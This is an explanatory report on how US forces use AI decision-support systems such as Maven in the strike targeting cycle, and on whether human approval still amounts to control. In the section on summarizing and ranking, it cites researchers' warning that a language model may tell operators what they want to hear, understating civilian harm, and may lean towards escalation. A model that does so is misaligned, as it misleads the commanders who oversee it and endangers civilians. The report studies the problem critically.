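# Human oversight of AI targeting recommendations in remote military strikes

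## How a remote strike is decided

A remote strike is an attack that people approve or carry out without seeing the target directly. They rely on aerial video, intercepted communications, databases and reports from people closer to the target. Armed forces have fought this way for decades. In the past few years, they have added software that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to search this data and propose targets. These proposals, called targeting recommendations, may point to a person, a vehicle or a building, or suggest how to strike one.

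US commanders insist that a person still decides. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in a March 2026 post, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). How much control that person has depends on what they can examine, what others have already checked and how much time remains. The most complete public accounts of how strikes are decided are American, though NATO forces follow a similar sequence.

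The official term for the process of deciding and carrying out a strike is the targeting cycle, though soldiers often call it the kill chain. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US manual on targeting, divides it into six phases. The commander sets objectives, the staff develop targets and then match weapons to them, the commander decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the attack, and analysts assess the result. The phases can overlap and repeat.

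### A target planned in advance

In a hypothetical case, analysts suspect that an enemy stores rockets in a walled compound on the edge of a town. Before anyone examines the compound, the joint force commander has set the campaign's objectives, the types of target to prioritize and the criteria for identifying them. Drones, satellites and listening stations then collect intelligence on the compound. Analysts create an electronic folder and record how the compound serves the enemy, how much its loss would hurt them and how soon they could replace it. A certified analyst measures the exact point the bomb should hit.

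If the compound might be something else, or might also serve civilians, the commander can ask the intelligence agencies for a further opinion. This step, called vetting, is optional, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because the agencies could not keep up. An agency's doubts do not bind the commander. A validation board then checks that the compound fits the commander's guidance and that an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force). The air, land or naval command that wants the compound struck nominates it for a particular period, and the staff rank all the nominations in one list.

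The rest of the decision depends on positive identification. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Close Air Support* (2014) defines it as "reasonable certainty" that a specific object in a specific place is a legitimate military target. For the compound, this means reasonable certainty both that the coordinates belong to it and that the enemy uses it for rockets. Even excellent evidence that the coordinates are right doesn't show that the enemy uses the compound. The targeting manual instead describes positive identification by its methods, such as visual recognition and electronic signals. Neither definition gives a numerical threshold for certainty, yet the Joint Chiefs of Staff say failed identification is the primary cause of unintended harm to civilians and their property in close air support.

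The staff also compare the compound with the no-strike list, a database of hospitals, schools, embassies, religious sites and other protected places. Intelligence staff are supposed to update it continuously. Some entries reflect policy and carry no legal protection of their own. One country noted in its reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (NATO, 2016) that attacking a listed place does not always break the law. Omissions and outdated entries matter more for civilians, because the check will not flag a clinic that nobody has entered or a school still recorded as a barracks.

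Certified analysts then estimate civilian harm, in what the US military calls a collateral damage estimate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) governs both the no-strike list and the estimate. The analysts model the effect of each proposed weapon on the surroundings, so that the staff can consider a smaller bomb, a different fuze or another direction of attack. The model leaves out weapon malfunctions, people who happen to pass by and secondary explosions. Leaving out secondary explosions would be a serious omission for a compound full of rockets. Crews do not need a formal estimate for guns and rockets of up to 105 millimetres that they aim directly from an aircraft, although the legal duties still apply.

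US commanders used to need approval from higher up for any strike expected to kill more than a set number of civilians. The Pentagon removed this cut-off from doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that without such a number, nothing forces commanders to discuss what level of civilian death is acceptable. The Pentagon maintained that its estimation process was rigorous. Under the current manual, no figure is decisive on its own, but strikes with a high enough expected civilian toll still go to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

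A military lawyer advises throughout on the law and the rules of engagement, but the decision belongs to the approving commander, the officer who has the authority to order the strike and is accountable for it. In a planned campaign, the commander approves, amends or rejects the ranked list as a whole. The compound is one entry on that list, and other people have compiled its supporting folder.

Planners then assign an aircraft and a weapon, and the crew receive their orders. Before the weapon is released, crew and staff should confirm that the compound is still at the location given in the folder and still worth attacking. Afterwards, analysts check whether the weapon hit. Later, they judge what the enemy has lost and what else the blast destroyed. They may recommend a second strike.

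This process leaves a good deal of time. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco put the standard lead time for planning and coordinating aircraft and crews at 72 hours. Work on the target folder may begin long before that, since regional commands keep target databases in peacetime. Even a thorough analysis can go out of date, though, if the rockets are moved and a family moves in.

### A target that appears during an operation

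Suppose instead that a drone crew notice men loading long tubes onto a truck outside the same compound. Nobody has planned for the truck, and it may be gone in ten minutes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this dynamic targeting, in contrast to the deliberate kind, and it normally falls within the current 24-hour period of operations. It has six steps:

- **Find.** A crew, an analyst or troops on the ground detect something that might be a target.
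- **Fix.** Operators turn more sensors on it to establish where it is and what it is. Positive identification belongs here.
- **Track.** Someone keeps it in view. If they lose it, they may have to identify it again.
- **Target.** Staff check it against the commander's guidance, the law and the no-strike list, estimate the civilian harm, choose a weapon and obtain approval.
- **Engage.** The crew receive the order and fire.
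- **Assess.** Crew and analysts report what the weapon did.

Staff must complete nearly the same checks in less time. The manual keeps the same general standard of diligence but acknowledges that staff may know such a target in less detail before they strike it. Staff estimate how long the truck will stay exposed, and that estimate determines how fast everyone must work. When one aircraft carries both the camera and the missile, the first two steps can merge, and coordination and approval become much shorter. The rules for estimating harm also do not limit a commander's right to act in self-defence. ALSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), from the Pentagon's centre for shared tactical manuals, covers all this in more detail, but its distribution is restricted, so outsiders cannot tell how short the checks may become.

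Many real cases lie between the compound and the truck. Staff may have had a folder on a mobile missile launcher for years but learn its location only on the day of the strike. They can prepare the legal analysis and choose the weapon early, then use the last minutes to decide whether the vehicle they have found is that launcher. Planned targets also go through the six steps, to confirm earlier decisions. Italy, however, entered a reservation to the NATO doctrine, stating that staff acquire positive identification during execution only when the targeting is dynamic.

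### The people, from the target outwards

Local forces, the allied troops or militias of the country where the strike falls, are often nearest the target. They may report an enemy position, ask for a strike on it or say who lives in a house, but they do not normally clear the aircraft to fire. The ground controller does that. In US usage this is a joint terminal attack controller (JTAC), a soldier specially qualified to direct aircraft onto targets. The controller speaks for the ground commander, and aircrews treat the controller's attack brief as that commander's order. An ordinary forward observer can pass on a target's position but is not qualified to control the attack.

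The aircraft overhead may or may not have people aboard. A drone crew, typically a pilot and a sensor operator, sits in a ground station that may be on another continent. The procedure hardly changes with the type of aircraft. A Pentagon lawyer told Manes, a lawyer in a suit for records on targeted killing, that the military generally treats weapons fired by drones the same as those fired by other aircraft. Video analysts, often at a different base, watch the same video as the crew and report what they see to the crew and the command.

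The strike cell is the room where staff bring together video, intelligence and requests from local forces, run the checks and present the case to the approving commander, who may be in the room or at a higher headquarters. Analysts, targeting officers and lawyers who examine a proposal before the strike all count as reviewers, and each sees only part of the case. In close air support, the Joint Chiefs of Staff hold the ground commander responsible for the result, provided that the crew have passed on all the relevant information they have and have the correct target.

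### What the ground controller must see

Close air support is air attack so near friendly troops that pilots and ground forces must coordinate in detail. The US Air Force sets no fixed distance for "close". US doctrine has three types of control for these attacks, which differ in what the controller must see and how much each clearance covers.

In Type 1 the controller must see both the attacking aircraft and the target, and clears each attack separately. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Aviation Employment Considerations*, a course text for new officers, reserves Type 1 for cases where the commander's risk assessment requires the controller to see both. In Type 2 the controller still clears each attack separately but may be unable to see the aircraft, the target or both, and can rely on an observer, a video feed or coordinates. In Type 3 the controller clears several attacks within one engagement,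 subject to stated limits, and again need not see the aircraft or the target. The crew then choose when to fire.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn against attaching a fixed level of risk to any type, so the type numbers are not a ranking of safety. A good video feed may show more than someone behind a wall can see. The Joint Chiefs also tell controllers to be especially careful with remote targeting.

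Brady (2020), a US Air Force pilot who flew the A-10 attack aircraft, describes how far a controller can be from a strike. In his example, based on a real event in the campaign against Islamic State, a crew finds a convoy 40 kilometres from the nearest friendly troops. A controller hundreds of kilometres away directs the attack by satellite radio, under Type 2, one bomb at a time. Brady considers this a misuse of the procedure. He argues that it exists to keep aircraft from hitting their own side, and that it only slows the crew down when no friendly troops are at risk. He has a point about the purpose, but the controller's clearance also gives someone the chance to refuse a strike to protect civilians. In Brady's example, that person knows the convoy only through what others send.

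### Decision support and autonomous weapons

AI can enter this sequence through an autonomous weapon or a decision-support system. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Such a weapon need not contain AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. A decision-support system may describe a situation, predict what will happen or recommend an action, but it only gives people information and does not fire weapons itself. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, it can kill people immediately, while the same error in a decision-support system does harm only if somebody acts on it.

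Diplomats and lawyers wrote most of the proposed rules with autonomous weapons in mind, because these are the more dramatic case and states have debated them for years at the United Nations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Support software seemed to leave the decision with people, as before. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, dispute that assumption, and reports from Gaza and Ukraine have since drawn wider attention to it. Blanchard and Bruun add that the line between support systems and autonomous weapons can blur in use. An officer who accepts every recommendation without reading it has turned a support system into something close to an autonomous weapon.

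Decision support can enter much earlier than autonomous weapons, which operate in the execution phase. For the invented compound, software could pick out the site from imagery and other data, propose it as a target and rank it above others. It could then suggest which unit should attack and, once the commander has approved, format and send the order, so AI would be involved both before and after human approval. Such software could help where analysts are scarce. General Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalled in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that he had too few analysts to process everything they collected. But software now does part of the work through which analysts used to form their own picture of a target.

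### What oversight means

Oversight of these systems is the ability to understand, question, change or stop a recommendation in time. A signature on its own doesn't show that the officer who approved the strike had this ability. An officer who understands the recommendation to strike the compound knows what evidence supports it and how old that evidence is. To question it, the officer needs a source other than the system, perhaps a second analyst or someone who can see the gate. The officer might change it by choosing a smaller bomb or a later time. To stop it, the officer needs the authority to refuse and a working line to the crew.

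Whether human oversight happens in time is the hardest part to judge from outside. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, stated in a sworn declaration that US forces had used AI to deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, as Task & Purpose confirmed. That averages about one target every three minutes. The average does not measure how long anyone spent on a given target, because many staffs work in parallel and some target folders may have been ready for months.

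## How an AI system produces a targeting recommendation

Several different programs can contribute to one targeting recommendation. One may find a vehicle in a satellite image, while another rates how closely a person's phone calls resemble those of known fighters. Other software combines reports about a building into a single record, and a language model may write the summary that an officer reads. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that debates about military AI should name the particular system, because a criticism of one often doesn't apply to another. The systems also make different kinds of errors, so a reviewer who can recognize a bad image detection may still miss a bad summary.

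### Detecting objects

Computer vision is software that finds and labels objects in images and video. Developers train it on pictures in which people have marked the tanks, trucks or launchers. In a new image, the software draws a box around each candidate and gives it a label and a score for how strongly the object matches that label. Someone also has to choose a threshold, the lowest score at which the software flags an object as a possible target. A false positive is a flag on something that isn't a target, and a false negative is a real target that scores below the threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

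Suppose the software examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. It flags 90 of the launchers and 1% of the other 9,900 vehicles, which makes 99 false positives. The software has classified almost 99% of the vehicles correctly, yet fewer than half of its 189 flags are launchers. If staff lower the threshold and the software flags 98 launchers but also 5% of the other vehicles, only about one flag in six is correct. The share of flags that are correct is the positive predictive value. For the same software and threshold, it falls as real targets become rarer among the objects examined.

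A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the label is right only if testers have checked the software on similar images and found that nine in ten labels with that score were correct. In 2021 the US Air Force described a target-recognition system whose confidence was far higher than its accuracy. No score amounts to positive identification, which has no numerical threshold.

Published accuracy figures are few and old. Press reports in 2024 said that Maven, the US military's main AI targeting software, recognized objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less often in snow. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps noticed an algorithm did worse as the weather shifted and worked with the developers to improve it. The models have changed since then, so the 60% figure is out of date. No comparable measurement from 2025 or 2026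 appears to be public. Newsmax reported in April 2026 that the Pentagon and Palantir, which built Maven's software, declined to comment on its performance in the Iran war.

Detection errors typically come from confusing things that look alike. In the earlier example of men loading long tubes onto a truck, the tubes could be rockets or drainpipes. Even a correct label does not show who is using the object or why.

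### Scoring people

Other software scores people by how closely their data resembles that of people whom analysts already believe to be fighters. The best-known example is Israel's Lavender, which rated people in Gaza. Wood and colleagues list phone calls, radio broadcasts, emails and social media posts among the data that military AI can analyse.

The typical error here is to treat someone who resembles fighters or has contact with them as a member of their group. A taxi driver, a doctor or a fighter's cousin may call the same numbers and visit the same houses as the fighters do. These errors are harder to check than errors in imagery, because an analyst can look again at a picture of a truck but can't see from a list of calls whether someone belongs to an armed group. If analysts were wrong about some of the people in the training data, the software will reproduce their mistakes.

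The threshold matters even more here because it determines how many people become possible targets. A commander can get more names by lowering the threshold, without learning anything new about anyone.

Facial recognition has the narrower purpose of identifying the person in a picture. Clearview AI, which offered its service to Ukraine, claims to hold 2 billion images from Russian social media. Wood and colleagues consider the system's overall reliability unclear. Even a correct match would give staff a name, and they would still have to establish what that person does.

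### Combining sources in one record

Fusion software gathers information from many sources and links it to one person, object or place. Palantir's MetaConstellation, for example, draws on satellites, radar, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media. Users can ask questions in ordinary language and set rules that trigger alerts. Much of this description comes from Palantir, and Wood and colleagues write that journalists often seem to repeat the company's marketing without scrutiny.

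Most fusion errors join information that doesn't belong together. For example, the software may add an intercepted call from one house to the record of the house next door. It may also count one report twice. If an informant tells two agencies the same story and both write it up, the record may appear to the reviewer to have two sources when it has only one.

### Summarizing, ranking and drafting

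A large language model is trained on huge quantities of writing and generates text by predicting likely continuations. In targeting software, it can summarize intelligence, rank targets and draft the case for striking one of them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give a hypothetical example in *AI Decision Support Systems*. Analysts ask for targets in an area and receive a ranked list, with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. When one target prepares to move, an analyst asks for new options that use only the forces already in position. The revised plan includes the larger blast radius of the available munition and an updated estimate of harm.

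Language models can also produce fluent statements that no source supports, known as hallucinations, or omit the doubts that an analyst attached to a report. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a model may give operators the answer they want, for instance by understating civilian harm when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. They also cite simulated nuclear crises in which leading models showed a marked bias towards escalation under time pressure. Their evidence comes from experiments, and they do not document any of these failures in a real operation.

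A mistaken justification can be harder to notice than a mistaken box on an image, because the officer reads a finished argument and has to go back to the original reports to find what is missing. Officials say that staff use Maven to process about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), and people can compare only a tiny part of that with the summaries. A wrong ranking can also go unnoticed, because a target near the bottom of the list may never reach a person.

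### Maven Smart System

Maven Smart System combines these functions. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage, and every US combatant command now uses the system, as Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes its design in detail and draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents.

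The system starts with data feeds. US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has risen significantly since. The software can place drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map, along with the positions of friendly forces and civilians. Staff used to collect this material from separate systems, sometimes as printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Project Maven in its early years, recalled that analysts spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it.

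Computer vision then searches the video and imagery and marks each possible target on the screen with a yellow box. Analysts are supposed to check the labels. To turn a detection into a proposed target, an operator selects it and moves it into a targeting workflow, where staff can pass it from one desk to the next. Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death* quotes a demonstration in which the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, describes selecting and moving the detection as "left click, right click, left click".

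Maven next proposes ways to strike the target. An algorithm ranks the available aircraft and other weapons, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The software sends the request to the people who must approve it. Once they approve it, the user can send the order and watch the result from the same screen, and analysts can store their damage assessments there too. Rozouvan spoke with Palantir representatives in May 2026 and reported in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that militaries can automate parts of this sequence. When they do, a person approves the target and the software connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved a target and passed it on by phone or tablet.

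The language tools run on top of these systems. One lets users analyse documents they upload, and another provides assistants that answer questions about the data. Language models can also search thousands of detections for patterns over time, Sean Batir told the journalist Katrina Manson. Batir was formerly Project Maven's technology chief at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles the US government's imagery analysis. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* quotes a BBC source as saying that officials often used the technology to write one-page briefs that went up the chain of command. A commander who reads only the brief before giving approval is two steps removed from the imagery.

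The reviewer sees a map, a boxed image with its label and a ranked set of weapons. Maven restricts data by role and security clearance, so two people reviewing the same target may have different evidence. Analysts who concentrate on flagged images will tend to miss what the software didn't flag. Reviewers may also not know why the software flagged something. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) retells Manson's account of an army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the software had flagged each item.

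CSIS, however, maintains that Maven can speed up decisions without losing analytical rigour, and an analyst who no longer spends the day collecting data does have more time to examine it. But CSIS offers no measurement of rigour, and Manson's targeter is only one case. The outcome depends on whether commanders let analysts use the saved time for checking or ask them for more targets.

Maven also changes who handles the intelligence. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), Manson told Hendrix that much of Cukor's effort went into bypassing the intelligence branch and delivering AI directly to the officers who run operations. Cukor had seen useful information arrive too late or not at all, so the aim is understandable. But each handover between branches had also given another person a chance to object.

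### Which language models Maven uses now

Anthropic's Claude supplied Maven's language functions when the Iran war began. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that barred using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, the day before the first strikes, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out.

Sources disagree about when Maven stopped using Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, said in September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". The BBC's sources said that Pentagon staff were still using Claude in late September, including in operations against Iran, and described it as embedded in Maven. Both accounts can be true only if this late use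 took place outside Maven. The Pentagon announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said a few days later that the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and openly downloadable ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron. He was speaking of the whole department, in an interview that Stan (2026) describes in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. Michael, speaking specifically about Maven, said its users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. The best-supported answer is therefore that Maven uses ChatGPT and Grok, but neither man said in his published remarks which model does a given task, such as ranking targets.

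Two models can summarize the same reports differently, so testers who had learned where Claude tends to go wrong would have to repeat that work for each replacement and each new version.

### What the speed claims count

The most quoted claim about Maven comes from Probasco's paper, which found that the 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 staff, had matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell, which had about 2,000. The figure doesn't measure how many targets were correct, and the passage doesn't give the number of targets for either cell. The corps achieved this in exercises that progressed from simulations to live fire at practice targets, whereas the 2003 cell was fighting a war. Probasco relied on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors and a visit to one exercise, and cited no published measurement for the comparison.

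CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published Probasco's paper, restated the claim in 2026, and Palantir has since used it on an earnings call, according to The Stack's *Palantir says AI means Pentagon can use 20 people instead of 2000*, but neither added a new measurement. Army leaders also told Probasco's team of a goal of making 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

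Manson reports that language models raised Maven's capacity from about 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day. CSIS reports a matching fivefold increase in targeting speed, citing an anonymous National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency official quoted in Manson's book. An unnamed official's estimate is weaker evidence than a test, and nobody has published the method behind the estimate. The daily figures count targets the system can process, not targets that forces strike or that prove to be lawful.

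In the Iran war, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but by CSIS's count they settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a total of 13,000 after one month, an average of about 430 a day. Forces were striking less than a tenth of the targets the software could supposedly process. The limit could have been aircraft, munitions, worthwhile targets or staff to check them, but the totals don't show which.

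Sankar, who works for the company that sells the software, says that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. That leaves about 14 seconds per strike, too little time for one person to examine the evidence behind every target. Sankar was talking about planning, so other people may have checked the targets beforehand. If they had not, nobody had examined the evidence behind every target.

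Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that militaries currently use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. He doubts that faster strikes bring victory, and the speed figures don't show whether they do.

### When the underlying record is out of date

A system can work as designed and still propose a wrong target. Suppose a family now lives in the walled compound from the planned strike, but the database still lists it as a rocket store. Computer vision correctly detects a walled building, and fusion software correctly matches its coordinates to the record. The ranking algorithm puts it near the top because rocket stores are a priority. The language model accurately summarizes the record, and the system recommends bombing the family's home.

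A high score does not rule out error, because it measures how well the data fit together, and the data are old. Extra sources help only if they are independent and recent, since three reports that repeat the original entry will look like separate confirmation.

A recorded correction may never reach the software. In case studies of ammunition supply and air planning, CSET found that much of the data such systems need sits in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. In February 2026, a strike hit a school in Minab, Iran. An analyst had noted changes at the site as early as 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to Bloomberg findings relayed in The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

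Staff may also assume that the software checks the age of its data. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that officials told Bloomberg some Central Command personnel had expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding its deficiencies. After the strike, the company built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The tools can find a contradiction only if both pieces of information are in data they can search.

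## Three views of what human approval achieves

In every system described so far, a person approves the strike. US commanders take this to mean that people remain in control. Human rights groups and some lawyers reply that approval can be meaningless if the person approving lacks time, information or the freedom to refuse. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, and several specialists in military AI think approval can amount to control, but only under conditions that armed forces have to create and check.

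### Commanders decide and software speeds the work

Admiral Cooper said in a video on 11 March 2026 that humans make the final decisions. He also said that AI tools could cut processes from hours or days to seconds, as DefenseScoop reported in *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. At a Pentagon briefing on 16 April, he repeated that humans make the final decisions, according to New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026). That spring, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee, "AI is not making lethal decisions," as Lyngaas reported in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*.

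At a committee hearing on 30 April, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand told Hegseth she had yet to hear him promise that AI would not make final targeting determinations, according to Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026). Part of the disagreement is over what counts as making the decision. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who was the main attack planner for the coalition air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that AI may support the kill chain but must not control it. His test is whether commanders and operators keep appropriate human judgement over the use of force. US forces have long used automation in targeting, so in his view the use of software does not by itself show that humans have given up the decision.

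Commanders and officials make four main arguments for this position, starting with responsibility. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". An officer who expects to answer for a strike on the walled compound has more reason to ask how old the evidence is than one who could shift part of the blame onto an algorithm, which cannot be court-martialed.

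Faster processing should also leave more time for judgement. General Michael "Erik" Kurilla, Cooper's predecessor, recalled that in Afghanistan the ability to gather and analyse data partly limited the pace of operations. He said AI now presents hundreds of thousands of data points to a commander more coherently. Gregory Allen, who helped design the Pentagon's current AI policy, told Good Morning America that in 2019 a model could detect 20 people in a drone image. A current model, he said, can also detect that none of them was there the day before, that they are standing by a vehicle of a certain range and that they have weapons nearby. Allen compares this output to the first draft of an intelligence report, which a human analyst then reviews. The analyst starts with a draft to criticise instead of unsorted images. If those images contained a sign that a family had moved into a compound,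 the software might flag it.

People also make mistakes without AI. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's warning about failed identification dates from 2014, three years before Project Maven began. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Lyngaas that AI is only as good as its data and that people are no different. A fair test would therefore compare staff who use the software with staff who don't, who can be tired or missing reports, rather than with a perfect reviewer. Corn still criticized current policy, describing the Pentagon's approach as sprinting as fast as possible with scissors.

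The last argument is that slower forces lose. "We absolutely have to stay ahead," Hegseth told the senators on 30 April. Ross Coffman, a retired Army general, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran are trying to replace people with AI in ways the United States is not. Allen believes the United States has better military AI than Russia, but that Russia is willing to introduce AI faster because it cares less about civilian casualties and friendly fire.

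Ukraine's argument is about survival. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Defense Ministry's AI centre, told the Associated Press that AI already helps Ukrainian troops hold positions against a larger army and reduces their casualties. In remarks relayed in Euromaidan Press' *AI makes it possible to automate parts of kill chain* (2026), he warned that democracies that do not invest in AI risk losing the ability to defend themselves. This argument is strong when the target is a missile launcher about to fire, but much weaker when it is a building that will still be there next week.

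Critics object that the person who gives final approval simply accepts what the software proposes. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* answers that analysts verify the intelligence and legal teams review it before a commander decides. A quick approval may therefore follow hours of other people's work. But if the analyst, the lawyer and the commander all rely on the same Maven record, rather than on separate evidence, they can all approve the same mistake. Kurilla said that the system he built at Central Command could handle more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours, with capacity for more. The number of proposed targets that reviewers reject would be a better test of the commanders' claim than another assurance.

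### Approval can be empty

In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Rosa Villar, a doctoral researcher in international law at the University of Aberdeen, distinguishes human control from human judgement. Villar describes control as keeping people able to intervene in time, and judgement as working out whether a particular target is lawful in the circumstances. An officer with a working "reject" button has control in this sense but may lack the information needed to judge.

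Villar's example is a civilian who takes part in the fighting and loses legal protection only while doing so. A soldier therefore has to consider what the person is doing at that moment. A man loading rockets onto a truck may be a lawful target, but may not be one when he is at home the next day. Software that has learned which features tend to go together can flag him on both days. The operator then receives a target recommendation without the context needed to interpret the data, and approval becomes what she calls a "nominal input".

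Villar accepts AI tools in warfare that display information and leave people to work out who is a lawful target, but objects to those that generate the target profile themselves. The distinction is useful but hard to apply to Maven, which does both on one screen. For example, a yellow box around a truck shows the analyst where the truck is and also marks it as the one to look at.

Villar also suspects a political motive. The public distrusts autonomous weapons because it does not believe they can take care to spare civilians, and having a person authorize each target makes the technology look acceptable. She considers that legitimacy an illusion. The commanders' assurances are not evidence on this point, because commanders would give them whether or not the approving officer could judge the target.

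At a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026), witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). Anna Mysyshyn, director of the Institute for Innovative Governance, cautioned against reducing the person to an approval button.

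Volume makes this more likely. Ukraine's Avengers software, which analyses drone and camera feeds, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine Operational Realities from Ukraine’s Frontline*. One person working around the clock would have about 50 seconds to check each one. Ukraine has many people for this work, and an identified vehicle is not yet a proposed strike, so the actual time available for each check must be longer. Ukrainian officials insist that the software filters information for people and does not replace their judgement, but The Cipher Brief asks at what point exhausted analysts stop really checking what they approve.

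### The call for a moratorium

Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on states' use of any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. It made the proposal in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for informal United Nations talks in Geneva that June. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of more than 300 groups, shares this position. The moratorium would cover generative AI, such as the language models in Maven. Human Rights Watch treats autonomous weapons separately and wants a treaty on them.

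People can disagree about whether AI was the "basis" for a strike. If software flags a compound and analysts then confirm from other evidence that it holds rockets, a commander could argue that the AI was not the basis for the strike. A critic could answer that nobody would have looked at the compound without the software.

Human Rights Watch says the moratorium could end once states meet several conditions. Systems that contribute to the use of force would have to exclude unreliable data and data gathered in breach of human rights. People would need meaningful control at a speed and scale they can mentally handle, and life-and-death decisions could not become automatic in practice. Human Rights Watch also asks that systems be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, and that states disclose how they use them.

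Its reasoning starts with testing. The law requires attackers to anticipate and limit the effects of their weapons and methods, which they cannot do if nobody has established how a system behaves. It is hard to prove formally that an AI system is reliable, so engineers rely on simulations and field trials, which give only a partial picture. Human Rights Watch objects that, in practice, testing continues on the battlefield. Withdrawing a system after it fails does not undo the harm it has caused, and data from one war may not reliably predict how the system will behave in the next.

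The law requires all feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends on the circumstances, including the time available. Human Rights Watch accepts this but argues that a force cannot create the time pressure itself and then use it as an excuse. A headquarters that decides to hit 1,000 buildings in a day has set its own deadline, unlike one whose target is a truck that may drive off in ten minutes.

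The remaining concern is judgement, because users tend to defer to the machine and cannot correct for unreliable conclusions they have no way of noticing. A decision-maker then applies the law to "a representation of the situation that they have no means of testing". Human Rights Watch traces this to several causes besides the algorithm, including secret data, the interplay of many components, poor documentation and lack of training. A more transparent algorithm would fix only one of these causes. The organisation fears that states will gradually accept a lower standard of protection for civilians as they substitute probabilities for legal assessment.

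A group of organizations and individuals went further on 16 June 2026. In Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), they call on states to halt the use of AI tools in military targeting and to stop exporting them for military kill chains. They also want technology companies to refuse contracts with armed forces that may be violating international law. They argue that even software that works as intended speeds up killing and makes it routine.

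Supporters of a halt have to explain why one side should hold back if its rivals will not. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch, discussing mainly autonomous weapons, answered in Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* that the United States is ignoring its own power to shape international norms. She pointed to the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, which came about despite objections from some major military powers. The precedent is encouraging for campaigners, but it has limits because outsiders usually can't tell whether software proposed a target, while investigators can dig up a landmine.

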